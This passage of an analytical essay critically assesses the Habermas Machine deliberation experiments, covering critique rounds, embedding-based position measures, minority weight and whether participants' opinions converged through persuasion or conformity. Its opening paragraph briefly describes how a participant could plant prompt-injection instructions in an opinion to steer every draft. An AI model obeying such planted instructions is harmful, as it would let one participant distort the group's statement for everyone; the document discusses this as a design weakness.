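Someone could also include instructions to the language model in their opinion, an attack known as prompt injection. Because the generative model processes all the opinions together, one person's instructions could affect every draft. The reward model processes one opinion at a time, so the instructions shouldn't change anyone else's predicted vote unless they are also copied into the drafts.

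Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith, but none of their seven experiments tested what happens when they don't. Participants had little reason to act in bad faith, since no law or budget depended on the outcome. Their honesty under those conditions is weak evidence that people would be honest in a council consultation on closing a school. A direct test would pay some participants a bonus if the winning statement took a particular side, and compare their groups with groups where nobody was offered one.

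### Does voting make anyone think?

A voting rule can only combine the rankings it is given. A different rule might improve aggregation by protecting the two supporters, avoiding arbitrary ties or stopping near-copies from splitting a majority. But if an opponent ranks the local trial last because he wrongly believes that no country has ever tried one, every rule discussed here will count his ranking the same as an informed one.

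Participants take no part in the simulated election, so it can affect their thinking only afterwards, through the statements it selects for them to read. People might encounter fewer unfamiliar reasons under a rule that always favoured the majority's preferred draft than under one that gave minorities a veto. But a veto could also have the opposite effect, by removing a sharply argued statement that one side disliked and leaving a bland one.

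To rank four statements in the real election, a participant has to decide which one she agrees with most, and that may force her to work out what she cares about. The supporter who has to choose between a local trial and better politics lessons may realise that having young people informed matters more to her than having them vote at once. But if the four statements are nearly identical, she is mostly comparing phrasing.

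None of the experiments in the *Science* article separates the effect of ranking group statements from the effect of reading them. Participants who read group statements always ranked them too, including in the critique exclusion and human mediator experiments. Comparing these participants with the opinion exposure groups can't separate the two effects either, because those groups read different texts.

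A cheap experiment could test whether ranking the statements improves people's thinking. Researchers could give every group the same four statements and the same amount of time, but ask only half of the groups to rank them. Everyone would then write down the best reason they could think of on each side of the question. If the people who ranked the statements gave better reasons, or could explain the other side's reasons more fairly, ranking would have helped, whichever statement won.

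## What do critiques and revision change?

After participants rank the four statements, each writes a critique of the winner. This is the only stage of a session where they must respond in writing to a text built from other people's views, so it is a likely place for them to reconsider their own. But the experiments on this stage measured how critiques change the next statement, and they provide much less evidence about the people who write the critiques.

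### From critiques to a revised statement

The critique task allows more than criticism. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues explain that a comment can express approval or disapproval, or suggest ways to improve the text. One person might write "I agree with all of this", another might repeat their original opinion, and a third might respond to a reason given in the statement.

The generative model then receives the first winning statement and everyone's critiques, along with the question and the opinions. The reward model receives each person's critique along with their opinion. Drafting and selection otherwise work as they did for the first statements, and the group rates and ranks the revised statements.

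Like an opinion, a critique can influence all 16 drafts, but it can influence only one of the five predicted rankings that decide between them, its author's. Suppose a participant who supports lowering the voting age to 16 asks for a sentence about tax, and four of the drafts include one. Her predicted ranking may put those drafts at the top, but they can still lose if the other four rankings put them near the bottom.

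Critiques can also conflict. If the supporter wants a sentence about tax and an opponent wants a shorter text, the result depends on what the model learned from earlier sessions, and neither gets an explanation.

The new drafts may stay close to the first winner because the model works from it. According to the 2026 paper, the system's only safeguard against repetition was that the model could not propose exactly the same candidate twice.

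In the session on compulsory voting, revision changed only small details. According to a second-hand summary, the first winning statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mainly opposed it. The statement also proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. The critiques were the group's first chance to object to this idea, but one participant, who disagreed with the rest, stopped taking part during that phase.

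In an invented example of how comments can change the wording, three members of a group oppose letting 16-year-olds vote and two support it.

| Critique | First statement | Revised statement |
|---|---|---|
| A supporter objects that "we" doesn't include her | "We think the voting age should stay at 18." | "Most of us think the voting age should stay at 18." |
| The other supporter says the text ignores young taxpayers | No mention of tax | "Some of us think that 16-year-olds who work and pay tax should have a vote." |
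| An opponent worries that politics lessons could be biased | "Schools should teach more politics." | "Schools should teach more politics, without favouring any party." |

All five people might like the second text better, because the supporters can now recognize their views in it and it includes the safeguard the opponent wanted. But nobody in the example has changed their view on the voting age or their reasons for it.

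In the experiments, participants could comment only once. If the revised statement misrepresented someone's critique, that person could rank it low or choose the first winner instead, but couldn't explain the mistake. The 2026 paper notes that the process could continue for more rounds. This would partly meet a demand that Zaghouani finds among the system's critics, that participants be able to contest and reshape how it represents them.

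### Do people prefer the revised statement?

At the end of each round, participants chose between the first winning statement and the revised winning statement. Tessler and colleagues found that people in the three main task cohorts preferred the revised statement 68% (95% CI 66–71%), 64% (62–66%) and 66% (64–69%) of the time. The preference remained significant after the researchers controlled for length, and the representative sample in the virtual citizens' assembly also preferred the revised statements.

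The preference of about two to one is larger than participants' 56% to 44% preference for the system's statements over the human mediators'. Both statements in the two-to-one comparison had won a vote in the group, so it wasn't a comparison between a carefully selected text and an ordinary one.

However, participants always saw the revised statement second, after they had written a critique and gone through another round of rating and ranking. People sometimes value a thing more because they have worked for it, which psychologists call effort justification. Tessler and colleagues cite a 1959 study by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills of how a severe initiation affects people's liking for a group. Someone who has spent several minutes helping to improve a statement might likewise want to believe that it has improved.

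### The critique exclusion experiment

To test this explanation, the team recruited 245 new participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual. They then rated and ranked statements from two versions of the system, one that had received the critiques and one that hadn't.

This design suits the problem because participants had done the same work before reading either kind of statement and judged both kinds at the same stage of the session. If effort or timing were the whole explanation, they should have liked both kinds equally.

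Participants ranked statements written with the critiques higher than those written without them. After the researchers controlled for length, the estimated effect was 0.34, with a standard error of 0.12 (p < 0.004). If this figure is on the log-odds scale, as the team's other preference results appear to be, a person choosing between one of each would pick the statement written with the critiques about 58% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 64%.

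The result shows that effort justification can't explain the whole preference for revised statements. It may still explain some of it, because 58% is lower than the 64% to 68% in the main task cohorts. That comparison is rough, since the participants were different and ranked several statements instead of choosing between two.

It is unclear whether the version written without critiques was still based on the first winning statement. The *Science* article describes that version in one place as an initial statement that omitted the critiques. If it was written without the first winner too, the two versions differed in two ways, and some of the revised statement's advantage could come from building on a text the group had already chosen rather than from the critiques.

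People may also like a statement because they recognise their own suggestion in it. The supporter who complained about the missing taxpayers may enjoy seeing that complaint addressed, whether or not the new sentence improves the statement. Researchers could check this by showing statements written with and without the critiques to people who held similar opinions but had written no critiques. If those people also preferred the statements written with the critiques, recognition would be an unlikely explanation.

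The simplest explanation is that critiques give the system more information about what people want. Participants write their opinions before seeing any statement, so they can't say how they would react to a particular sentence. The opponent who worries about biased lessons had no reason to mention that worry until a statement proposed more politics teaching. His critique adds a preference that his opinion left out, and the system can use it in the next statement. This improvement in aggregation could produce the whole result without any reflection.

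### How the team measured a statement's position

A revised statement could be popular because it gives the majority more of what it wants. To check whose views the statements represented, the team measured how strongly each text supported or opposed the proposal.

They used Sentence-T5, a language model that turns a text into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. We can think of each embedding as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where texts with similar meanings tend to be close together.

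For every question, the researchers embedded one text that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed. On taxes, for example, the first text was a short "yes" to raising them and the second a short "no". The position axis is the line from the disagreeing text's embedding to the agreeing text's embedding. The researchers projected every opinion and group statement onto this line by finding the point on it closest to the text's embedding.

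If y is the embedding of the "yes" text, n is that of the "no" text and x is that of the text to be scored, one way to write the projection is:

position(x) = (x − n) · (y − n) / ‖y − n‖²

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results, and ‖y − n‖ is the distance between the "yes" and "no" texts. On this scale, the "no" text scores 0 and the "yes" text scores 1.

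Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with the "no" text at (0, 0) and the "yes" text at (4, 0). An opinion at (3, 2) would score (3 × 4 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 0.75. An opinion at (3, −5) would also score 0.75, because the second number doesn't affect the projection. The researchers use "residual" for the part of the embedding that the projection leaves out.

The scores do contain information about people's positions. Scores for participants' own opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings people gave before the discussion, so they account for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in those ratings. They are useful for comparing averages over many groups, but too imprecise to show exactly where one person or statement stands.

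### Compromise and minority weight

On the position axis, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the opinions in their group. If we drew six opinions at random from the same population, the sixth would fall between the highest and lowest of the other five two-thirds of the time. Group statements fell inside the range much more often, as we would expect of compromises.

But the test is fairly easy to pass, because in a divided group a vague paragraph in the middle would fall within the range even if it contained none of the participants' reasons.

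The team's next analysis is more informative because it estimates how much each side contributes to a statement's position. It treats the statement's score as a weighted average of the opinions' scores:

s(statement) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is the score of participant i's opinion and wᵢ is its weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The researchers identified the minority from people's ratings of the position statement and added up the weights of its members. They did this separately for groups with different splits, such as four against one and three against two, and then averaged the results.

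On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, with a standard error of 0.03.

Suppose the majority's opinion is at +1 and the minority's is at −1. The first statement is then at 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × (−1) = 0.42, and the revised statement is at 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × (−1) = 0.28. Revision moves the statement a third of the way to the midpoint between the two opinions, but it remains on the majority's side.

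The true change could be larger or much smaller. A 95% interval around the revised weight runs from about 0.30 to 0.42, and its lower end is barely above the minority's actual share. The average also doesn't guarantee that any particular minority gets that weight. If half of the groups gave their minority a weight of 0.60 and the other half gave it 0.12, the average would still be 0.36.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that the system then writes a revised statement closer to the minority's view. This is plausible, but the weights alone don't show that the critiques caused the shift. The explanation would be much more convincing if, in the critique exclusion experiment, the minority's weight rose only in the statements written with the critiques.

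Tessler and colleagues argue that the shift towards the minority didn't simply take something away from the majority, because groups preferred the revised statements. The voting figures support this. If people in divided groups chose the revised statement about 66% of the time, as in the main task cohorts overall, then just over half of the majority must have chosen it, even if every member of the minority did. Many people in the majority must therefore have liked the revised text better, or at least not minded the concession enough to reject it.

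### What one axis leaves out

The position axis can't distinguish reasons for the same position. One person may oppose letting 16-year-olds vote because teenagers know too little about politics, and another because parties would start campaigning in schools. If a revision replaced the first reason with the second, the statement could keep the same score. But for a reader who had never thought about campaigning in schools, that might be the most important change in the text.

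In the invented example, changing "we" to "most of us" and adding the sentence about taxpayers would probably move the statement towards the minority. Adding a request for unbiased politics lessons would hardly move it, although the request answers a participant's concern. A minority weight of 0.36 therefore doesn't mean that 36% of the content came from the minority, or that the statement kept the minority's best argument.

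The axis also has no separate place for a new proposal. A proposal to try votes at 16 in local elections might score about the same as a statement that the group is evenly divided, even though only the proposal gives people something to accept or reject. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect because common ground often involves new combinations and framings that go beyond the opinions people started with.

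A revised statement might also move towards the middle because it has become vaguer, dropping the specific claims that one side disliked, rather than because it offers a real compromise. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, including Michiel Bakker, 2026) provides some evidence about how vagueness affects endorsement.

Dong and colleagues measure ambiguity by how much people disagree about what a text implies in particular cases. Each rater says whether the text permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and the researchers average the two answers into a score between 0 and 1. If x̄ is the average of those scores over all the raters, the disagreement about the case is:

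d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

For example, raters might judge whether the sentence "young people should have more say in local democracy" supports a council letting 16-year-olds vote in a local referendum. If the raters are evenly divided, x̄ is 0.5 and d is 1, the maximum. If x̄ is 0.9, d falls to 0.36. The ambiguity of the text is its average d over many cases.

The researchers applied this measure to the Habermas Machine's statements on eight topics, about 70 per topic. They included only groups that started with at least one supporter and one opponent. As statements became more ambiguous, fewer participants strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed only slightly, but the share who disagreed changed little. Ambiguous statements seem to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

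They found something similar on Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. In four public consultations, more ambiguous statements were no better at attracting support from both main opinion groups.

This makes it less likely that revised statements were popular because they were vague, but the evidence is indirect. Language models simulated the raters, and the researchers didn't check the models' judgments of the Habermas Machine's statements against human ones. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, simulated scores correlated at only 0.48 with human raters' scores. The study also shows only an association and doesn't account for statement length. Scoring the first and revised winning statements from the same sessions would show more directly whether revision makes a statement vaguer.

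### Does writing a critique change the writer?

The critique exclusion experiment can't show whether writing critiques changes how people think, because all 245 participants wrote them. No comparison group read the first winning statement without commenting on it. The experiment compares participants' judgments of two kinds of statement, and if writing a critique made everyone more thoughtful, or more stubborn, the effect would apply equally to both.

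The two experiments without a critique round don't supply the missing comparison either, because they differed from the main task in other ways. But the human mediator experiment suggests that people can move closer together without writing critiques, since views also converged in rounds that the human mediator won.

In surveys after the sessions, participants usually said they felt they had influenced the final outcome, according to the 2026 paper. Critiques may have contributed to that feeling, but the surveys asked about the whole process. Participants could also feel they had influenced the text without having reconsidered their own views.

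Writing a critique could help or hinder reflection. To comment on a statement, a participant has to read it fairly closely, and may come across a reason she hadn't considered. Putting an objection into words might also show her that it is weaker than she thought. But the task directs her attention to what is wrong with the text. If Mercier and Sperber are right about how people reason alone, a request for criticism gives her an easy way to defend what she already believes. Only the system replies to her critique, and it does so by changing the statement, never by defending it.

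The published data include each person's opinion and critique, so coders could look for signs of reflection. They could check whether a critique responds to a reason in the statement, concedes a point, or gives a reason missing from the person's opinion. The supporter who writes only that the statement ignores young taxpayers may be repeating her original opinion. If she instead wrote that she hadn't realised how many 18-year-olds move away just before their first election, and that this made her less sure of her argument about tax, she would have recorded a change in her reasoning and what prompted it.

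Even then, coders would have to be careful with new reasons. People have only five minutes to write their opinions, so a reason that first appears in a critique may be one they already held but left out. An explicit concession is better evidence, because the writer says that the statement affected her thinking. Many critiques may contain neither and only ask for different wording.

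## Why did participants' opinions converge?

People can prefer a revised statement without changing their minds about the issue. To find out whether views changed, Tessler and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the position statements from the start and end of the session. The system doesn't rewrite these statements, so better drafting can't directly raise agreement with them.

In the main task cohorts, groups were less divided at the end than at the start. This is the *Science* article's best evidence that participants reconsidered anything, but persuasion is only one possible explanation.

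### Measuring group agreement

The team measured group agreement as the gap between the share of a group that agreed and the share that disagreed. They counted everyone from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" as agreeing, and likewise for disagreeing. People who chose "neutral" counted towards the size of the group but not towards either side.

| Group of five | Group agreement (percentage points) |
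|---|---|
| 2 against 2, one neutral | 0 |
| 3 against 2 | 20 |
| 3 against 1, one neutral | 40 |
| 4 against 1 | 60 |
| 4 against 0, one neutral | 80 |
| 5 against 0 | 100 |

The measure is very sensitive to movement around the middle of the scale but doesn't register movement elsewhere. If an opponent of votes at 16 goes from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", her view has changed considerably, but the group's score stays the same. If she then moves one more step, to "neutral", the score of a group that was split three in favour and two against rises from 20 to 40.

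### How far the groups moved

Group agreement rose by 8.6 percentage points in the first main task cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third. The standard errors give 95% intervals of roughly 5 to 12, 6 to 12 and 2 to 10 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar increases in the other two.

A few people changing sides can produce a large increase in unanimity, because a group becomes unanimous as soon as its last dissenter switches. When one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, group agreement normally rises by 40 points. An average rise of 8.6 points is therefore equivalent to one such switch in about every five groups, or one person in 23. More people than that may have changed sides, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

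*The Peacemaking Machine* (The GovLab, 2025) reports that Tessler similarly described the shifts as small but significant at a public event in Boston, and said that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

### What participants reported

At the end of each round, participants also said whether their view had changed. They reported moving closer to the group's opinion 30.1% of the time, moving in some other way 4.6% of the time and not changing 60.3% of the time. When asked what now expressed their view best, they chose the final group statement 66.6% of the time and their own original opinion 33.3% of the time.

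Many participants must have said both that their view hadn't changed and that the group statement expressed it best. People who did not answer "no change" gave only 39.7% of the responses, so even if all of them had picked the group statement, at least another 26.9% must have come from people who reported no change. For them, the statement was apparently a better description of what they already thought, which is a success for aggregation.

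The 30.1% who reported moving closer to the group is also much larger than the net switch of about one person in 23. Some probably moved within their own side, for example from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". Others may have moved and then moved back, since they answered the survey right after a round but re-rated the position statement only at the end of the session. The question could also have prompted some of the answers, because being asked whether you have moved closer to the group suggests that people do.

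Tessler and colleagues also found that the more a participant endorsed the final group statement, the more closely their final position reflected the other members' initial positions. They suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. It may have, but a shift in opinion could also have led people to endorse the statement. For example, a supporter of votes at 16 who has already begun to doubt her position will find a sceptical group statement easier to endorse. The pattern could also arise because more accommodating people tend both to endorse the statement and to move towards the group.

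### What happened without a group statement

A group statement contains other people's views, and seeing those views may have been enough to make participants' opinions converge. The opinion exposure experiment tested this by having 372 people rate one another's opinions instead of group statements.

Their group agreement didn't change significantly (it fell by an estimated half a percentage point, P = 0.64). The difference between these groups and the ones that used the Habermas Machine was statistically significant (P = 0.0058).

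The opinion exposure groups did not converge, even though participants could count exactly how many people were on each side and read everyone's reasons as each person had written them. This suggests that learning they are outnumbered is not enough to make people converge, and neither is reading opposing reasons. The convergence in the main task cohorts required something more than the raw opinions.

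We can't tell from the experiment what that extra factor was, because the opinion exposure groups lacked both the group statement and the critique round. They also had less to read, since four opinions of average length total about 260 words, while eight group statements as long as those in the human mediator experiment total about 1,000. The participants themselves may also have differed, because the team recruited the opinion exposure groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two kinds of session.

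In the human mediator experiment, participants wrote no critiques and read only two statements per question, about 230 words in total. Yet the team's exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediator won. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* also describes group agreement as rising about as much under human mediators. If this is right, convergence requires neither a critique round nor much reading. A short text that represents the whole group's views may be enough.

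The evidence for this is weak, though. The researchers selected rounds in which the group preferred the human's statement, and those groups may have been unusual in other ways, such as being closer to agreement already. Those groups had also read the machine's statement in the same round, so either text could have influenced them. Tessler and colleagues conclude only that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself and not from anything distinctive about the AI.

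Researchers could separate the effect of reading group statements from the effect of writing critiques by randomly assigning each group to read either opinions or group statements, and either to write critiques or not. This would require four kinds of session.

### The drift towards the majority

Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. About 77% of the rounds in the main task cohorts (803 of 1,047) began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

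Random switching would probably have produced the opposite pattern, because a majority has more members to lose. If everyone in a group split three against two had the same 10% chance of changing sides, the minority would grow in about 22% of groups and the majority in only 14%. This is a rough benchmark, since people in the minority may be less sure of their views, or may be there only because they clicked carelessly the first time. But it suggests that the pull towards the majority was stronger than it looks from the raw percentages.

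Individual ratings also moved in the majority's direction. Tessler and colleagues distinguish this from convergence and call it parallel belief updating: people who start from different positions all move the same way. If one participant goes from "disagree" to "somewhat disagree" and another from "agree" to "strongly agree", both have moved towards the "agree" side but are still as far apart as before.

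A drift towards the majority could come from persuasion as well as conformity. Suppose three opponents and two supporters of lowering the voting age to 16 each write a paragraph of reasons. The group statement will tend to contain more reasons against the change than for it, and those reasons could sway a reader who cared only about the quality of the arguments.

### Tests for slanted statements

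Participants might also have moved towards the majority simply because the statements they read repeatedly favoured the majority's view. To test this, the team calculated the fraction of each group's statements that fell on the majority's side of the median opinion on the position axis. They then checked whether groups with a higher fraction moved further towards the majority.

They found no relationship (estimate 0.058, standard error 0.07, P = 0.37). They also used the virtual citizens' assembly to test whether statements that leaned towards "agree" led more people to change their view to "agree". That estimate was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07 (P = 0.152).

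These results do suggest that a crude slant is unlikely to explain large shifts. The 95% interval for the second estimate has an upper limit of about 0.25. If the team measured both quantities as proportions, as their description implies, raising the share of agree-leaning statements from 50% to 70% would win over at most another 5% of people (0.2 × 0.25). The largest shifts in the assembly were three times that size.

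But the tests can miss several kinds of bias.

- **Small effects.** The interval for the majority test runs from about −0.08 to 0.20, so it includes an effect more than three times the estimate.
- **Noise in the measure.** Position scores account for only 41% of the variation in people's own ratings. An imprecise measure of slant makes any real relationship look weaker than it is.
- **A slant shared by every group.** The tests compare groups with one another. If the model nudged all of them equally, there would be no difference to find.
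- **Slant in the reasons.** A statement can sit exactly in the middle of the axis and still give one side's best argument and the other side's worst.

Using the median as the dividing line also affects the test's result. Suppose five opinions have position scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The median is 0.7, which belongs to a member of the majority. A group statement at 0.6 is closer to the majority's opinions than to the minority's, but the test would count it as leaning towards the minority.

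Tessler and colleagues infer from the majority test that any movement came from the contents of the statements and not from mere exposure to the majority's view. The result doesn't justify that conclusion. If the contents persuaded people, we might expect statements that leaned more towards the majority to move them further, and the test found no sign of this. The null result counts against the simple explanation that slanted statements moved participants, but it doesn't establish that they responded to good arguments.

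### The virtual citizens' assembly

In the main task cohorts, different groups discussed different questions, so those cohorts couldn't show whether many groups would move the same way on one issue. The virtual citizens' assembly could, because every group discussed the same nine questions. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps to run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender identity, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023.

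Group agreement rose, as it had in the main task cohorts. In exploratory analyses, Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a common shift across groups on five of the questions.

| Question | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | Support rose from 60% to 75% | P < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | Support rose from 39% to 51% | P < 0.001 |
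| Encourage national pride | Support rose from 42% to 57% | P < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | Support rose from 77% to 85% | P < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero | Support rose from 75% to 80% | P < 0.05 |
| Free universal childcare from birth | Opposition rose from 33% to 41% | Not significant (P = 0.156) |
| Brexit | No change | None |
| Retirement age; value of the internet | No clear common shift | None |

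With nine questions, a result at P < 0.05 isn't very surprising. A standard correction would lower the threshold to about 0.006. The shifts on prisons and asylum are easily below that, but the other three may not be.

If people had just gone along with the larger side in their group, opinion across the assembly should have moved further towards the side that led at the start. Prisons, the minimum wage and net zero fit that pattern. Asylum and national pride may not, since fewer than half of the participants supported either proposal at first and more than half did at the end. We would need to know how many began as neutral to be sure, but conformity to a local majority is a hard way to explain these two results. They also don't look like the effect of a consistent political slant in the model, because easier asylum and more national pride usually appeal to different people.

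However, all five shifts were towards agreeing with the position statement shown. An hour of rating carefully balanced texts might make people readier to agree with anything. The results for Brexit and childcare are evidence against this, because a general readiness to agree should have affected opinions on those topics too. A simple check would be to give half the participants a position statement worded the other way round.

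The Habermas Machine may also have introduced the same new point in many groups. If it added its own point about prisons whenever the subject came up, as the 2022 system did with driver education, people in every group would have read it, and their opinions might all have moved together. They would have been persuaded by the model's argument instead of by one another's. The test for slant wouldn't detect this, because it measures only a statement's overall position.

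The assembly had no comparison group that rated the nine statements twice without a session in between. Participants also didn't hear from experts or look into the facts, so the results don't show how their opinions would have changed if they had been better informed. A researcher could compare the shifts with those in deliberative polls, which measure opinions before and after people read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging AI influence by this comparison, but warns that matching results can have different causes.

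### Were people persuaded by reasons?

The case for persuasion begins with the opinion exposure experiment, in which participants read opinions that other people had written in five minutes to express themselves. A supporter of votes at 16 who reads four of these opinions, perhaps including a rude one about teenagers, has to find the good points herself. A group statement could combine the same points clearly and leave out the insult, so that she considers them for the first time.

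Some evidence from live discussion suggests that well-argued reasons matter. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,232 statements from 116 groups of students and others at 38 American colleges and universities who deliberated online in 2021. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further towards it. The association was stronger where speakers justified their statements better, but not where they offered newer information. It was weaker but still present among people who hadn't spoken about the proposal themselves, so listening seems to have some effect. The analysis is observational, and those participants could hear and answer one another.

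If the same were true of the Habermas Machine, groups that received better-justified statements would change their opinions more. Researchers should be able to partly check this with the published data by coding how well each statement supports its claims and comparing that with the change in ratings. They would have to allow for the possibility that groups with thoughtful members both produce better statements and are more willing to change their opinions.

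The strongest reason for doubt is that the article doesn't analyse any answers from participants about which argument had persuaded them. At the Boston event, the philosopher José Luis Martí asked whether the system helps people agree through reasoned argument or only refines the common ground they already have. According to The GovLab, Tessler answered that the approach is "minimally deliberative".

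### Did they conform to the group's text?

Participants in the opinion exposure groups knew how many people disagreed with them but didn't yield. A text that begins "we think" may influence participants more than four separate opinions do. It presents the group's view as settled, so a participant who still disagrees is disagreeing with the group and not just with some of its members.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) gives some support to this idea. In its experiment, people and AI agents were members of the same groups. People in groups with many agents were the most willing to adopt expressions written by AI and the least satisfied with the resulting consensus. The researchers attribute this more to the pull of whatever had become central in the group than to persuasion. The Habermas Machine isn't a member of the group, and its participants endorse the results,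 so the comparison shows only that people can converge on a text without being convinced by it.

Participants may also trust the text because a machine wrote it. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a May 2025 letter to *Science* that trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method, and that its perceived objectivity may have influenced how participants judged it. Opinions converged similarly in rounds that a human mediator won, which suggests that deference to a machine isn't the whole explanation.

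To test for conformity, researchers could show the same statement to several groups, telling some that it expressed their own group's view and others that it came from a group they would never meet. If participants changed their opinions only when told that the statement was their own group's, the reasons in it would have had little influence.

Goyal and colleagues suggest another way to look for conformity, using data that researchers already have. When people conform, they all tend to edge towards the middle but stay in the same order, from most to least in favour, whereas the order changes when they reconsider. Here are five invented participants who rate a proposal from 0 to 10.

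| Participant | Before | After: everyone edges inwards | After: some people reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Both "after" columns contain the same five numbers, so any measure of how spread out the group is will treat them as identical. If 5 counts as neutral, group agreement is 0 throughout. Goyal and colleagues tell them apart with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It takes every pair of people and checks whether the two are still in the same order:

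τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. When everyone moves slightly towards the middle, all ten pairs keep their order and τ is 1. When some people reconsider, five pairs keep their order and five reverse it, so τ is 0.

In two large deliberative polls run with Meta, people who deliberated had a lower τ than a control group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, so deliberation reshuffled opinions even where it didn't bring people together. Tessler and colleagues don't report this calculation. Their virtual citizens' assembly would be the best place to try it, because many people there rated the same nine statements. But careless answers also lower τ, so a low value means little without a control group.

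### Did the text express views they already had?

Some participants may have started without a clear position. Someone who vaguely feels that young people deserve more say, but doesn't trust schools to teach politics fairly, might choose "neutral" when asked about lowering the voting age to 16. After reading a statement that puts both feelings into words, they may realise that they support the change as long as the lessons are unbiased, and choose "somewhat agree". Their values and reasons haven't changed, but they understand better what follows from them.

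This would explain why so many people said both that their view hadn't changed and that the group statement expressed it best. It explains the rise in group agreement less convincingly. Finding the right words could just as easily move a neutral participant away from the group as towards it, unless the statement favoured one answer. Finding better words also can't, alone, explain why a person would switch from "disagree" to "agree".

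This counts as reflection if the participant has thought about her reasons, as when a statement sets two of her beliefs side by side and she sees for the first time that they conflict. It doesn't count if she adopts a fluent paragraph because that is easier than writing another one. Both cases would look the same in the ratings, as would the linguistic compromise that Sætra worries about on BLOG@CACM.

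### Did asking twice make the difference?

People often answer a question differently the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. In the two Meta polls, Goyal and colleagues found that the control groups' opinions consistently became less spread out between the surveys, although these groups received no briefing and had no discussion. In a study without a control group, researchers could have mistaken this convergence for an effect of deliberation.

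Rating the position statements twice probably didn't by itself cause the rise in group agreement in the main task cohorts. Participants in the opinion exposure groups also rated the statements twice in one session, and their group agreement stayed the same.

It doesn't rule out measurement effects that depend on the group statements. After reading one that supports votes at 16 together with better politics lessons, an opponent may take the position statement to include the lessons. She now rates it "somewhat agree", although her view of the policy is the same and she would still oppose lowering the age without the lessons. Asking participants at the end what they took the position statement to mean would show how often this happens.

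Different explanations could be true of different people in the same group. The comparisons make it unlikely that repeated measurement or a simple headcount produced the whole rise. Persuasion and conformity to the group's text remain about equally plausible, because every participant who read the reasons in a group statement also read that those reasons were the group's.

### How much of this is reflection?

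The results pass part of the test of change, because some participants' positions on the issues were different at the end. Endorsement of the group statement alone could not have shown this. Changes in people's reasons are harder to find, because participants wrote their opinion only once. In the session on compulsory voting that the LessWrong explainer describes, four of the five participants ended up against fining people who don't vote, and some added details about how their view had changed. Coders could usefully sort such comments by whether they mention an argument, what other people thought, or neither. The main article includes no such analysis.

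The experiments show that the mediated sessions made participants' opinions converge, while reading raw opinions didn't. They don't show whether participants changed their minds because of reasons.

The main article reports no test of whether the convergence lasted. The virtual citizens' assembly could have included one, because the same people attended three weekly sessions. Asking them in the third session to rate the first week's statements again would have taken a few minutes.

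It also reports no test of what participants knew, whether they could explain the other side's reasons, or whether their beliefs had become more coherent. The reports of learning in Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper can't replace such a test, because people can feel they have learned something even when what they read was wrong. In the assembly, a short factual quiz before and after the discussion of prisons could have shown whether the 15-point rise in support came with a better understanding of who is in prison and why.

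## Which design changes could help participants reflect?

The Habermas Machine gives participants no fact-checking, expert evidence or direct exchange with one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. In August 2025, in an earlier version of their 2026 paper, they suggested ways to provide evidence and some questioning while keeping participants apart.

### Evidence and coaching before the group stage

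The main proposal is an individual stage, in which each participant talks with an AI before the group stage. Tessler and colleagues describe two roles for the AI. As an assistant, it would explain the topic, help people test their assumptions and correct false beliefs, using sources the organisers have vetted or a web search. As a coach, it would ask clarifying questions to help people work out what they think and put it into words. Coaching might also narrow the gap between people who write well and people who don't.

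Suppose an opponent of votes at 16 believes that nobody has tried it. An assistant could tell him that 16-year-olds already vote in Scottish council elections, and he might reconsider. A coach might instead ask what he fears would go wrong. If he then writes down a worry he has always had, that parties would campaign in schools, the reward model can predict his rankings more accurately. That improves aggregation, but his view hasn't changed. Coaching produces reflection only if a question leads him to a reason or doubt he didn't already have.

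Tessler and colleagues also suggest letting participants challenge factual claims during the group stage. The idea is modelled on Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to one another's posts. Participants would write notes on doubtful claims, and a procedure like the Habermas Machine's would select the notes with broad support. This could stop a false claim about turnout from entering a group statement unchallenged. But a note with broad support could still be wrong, so the notes would need to be checked too.

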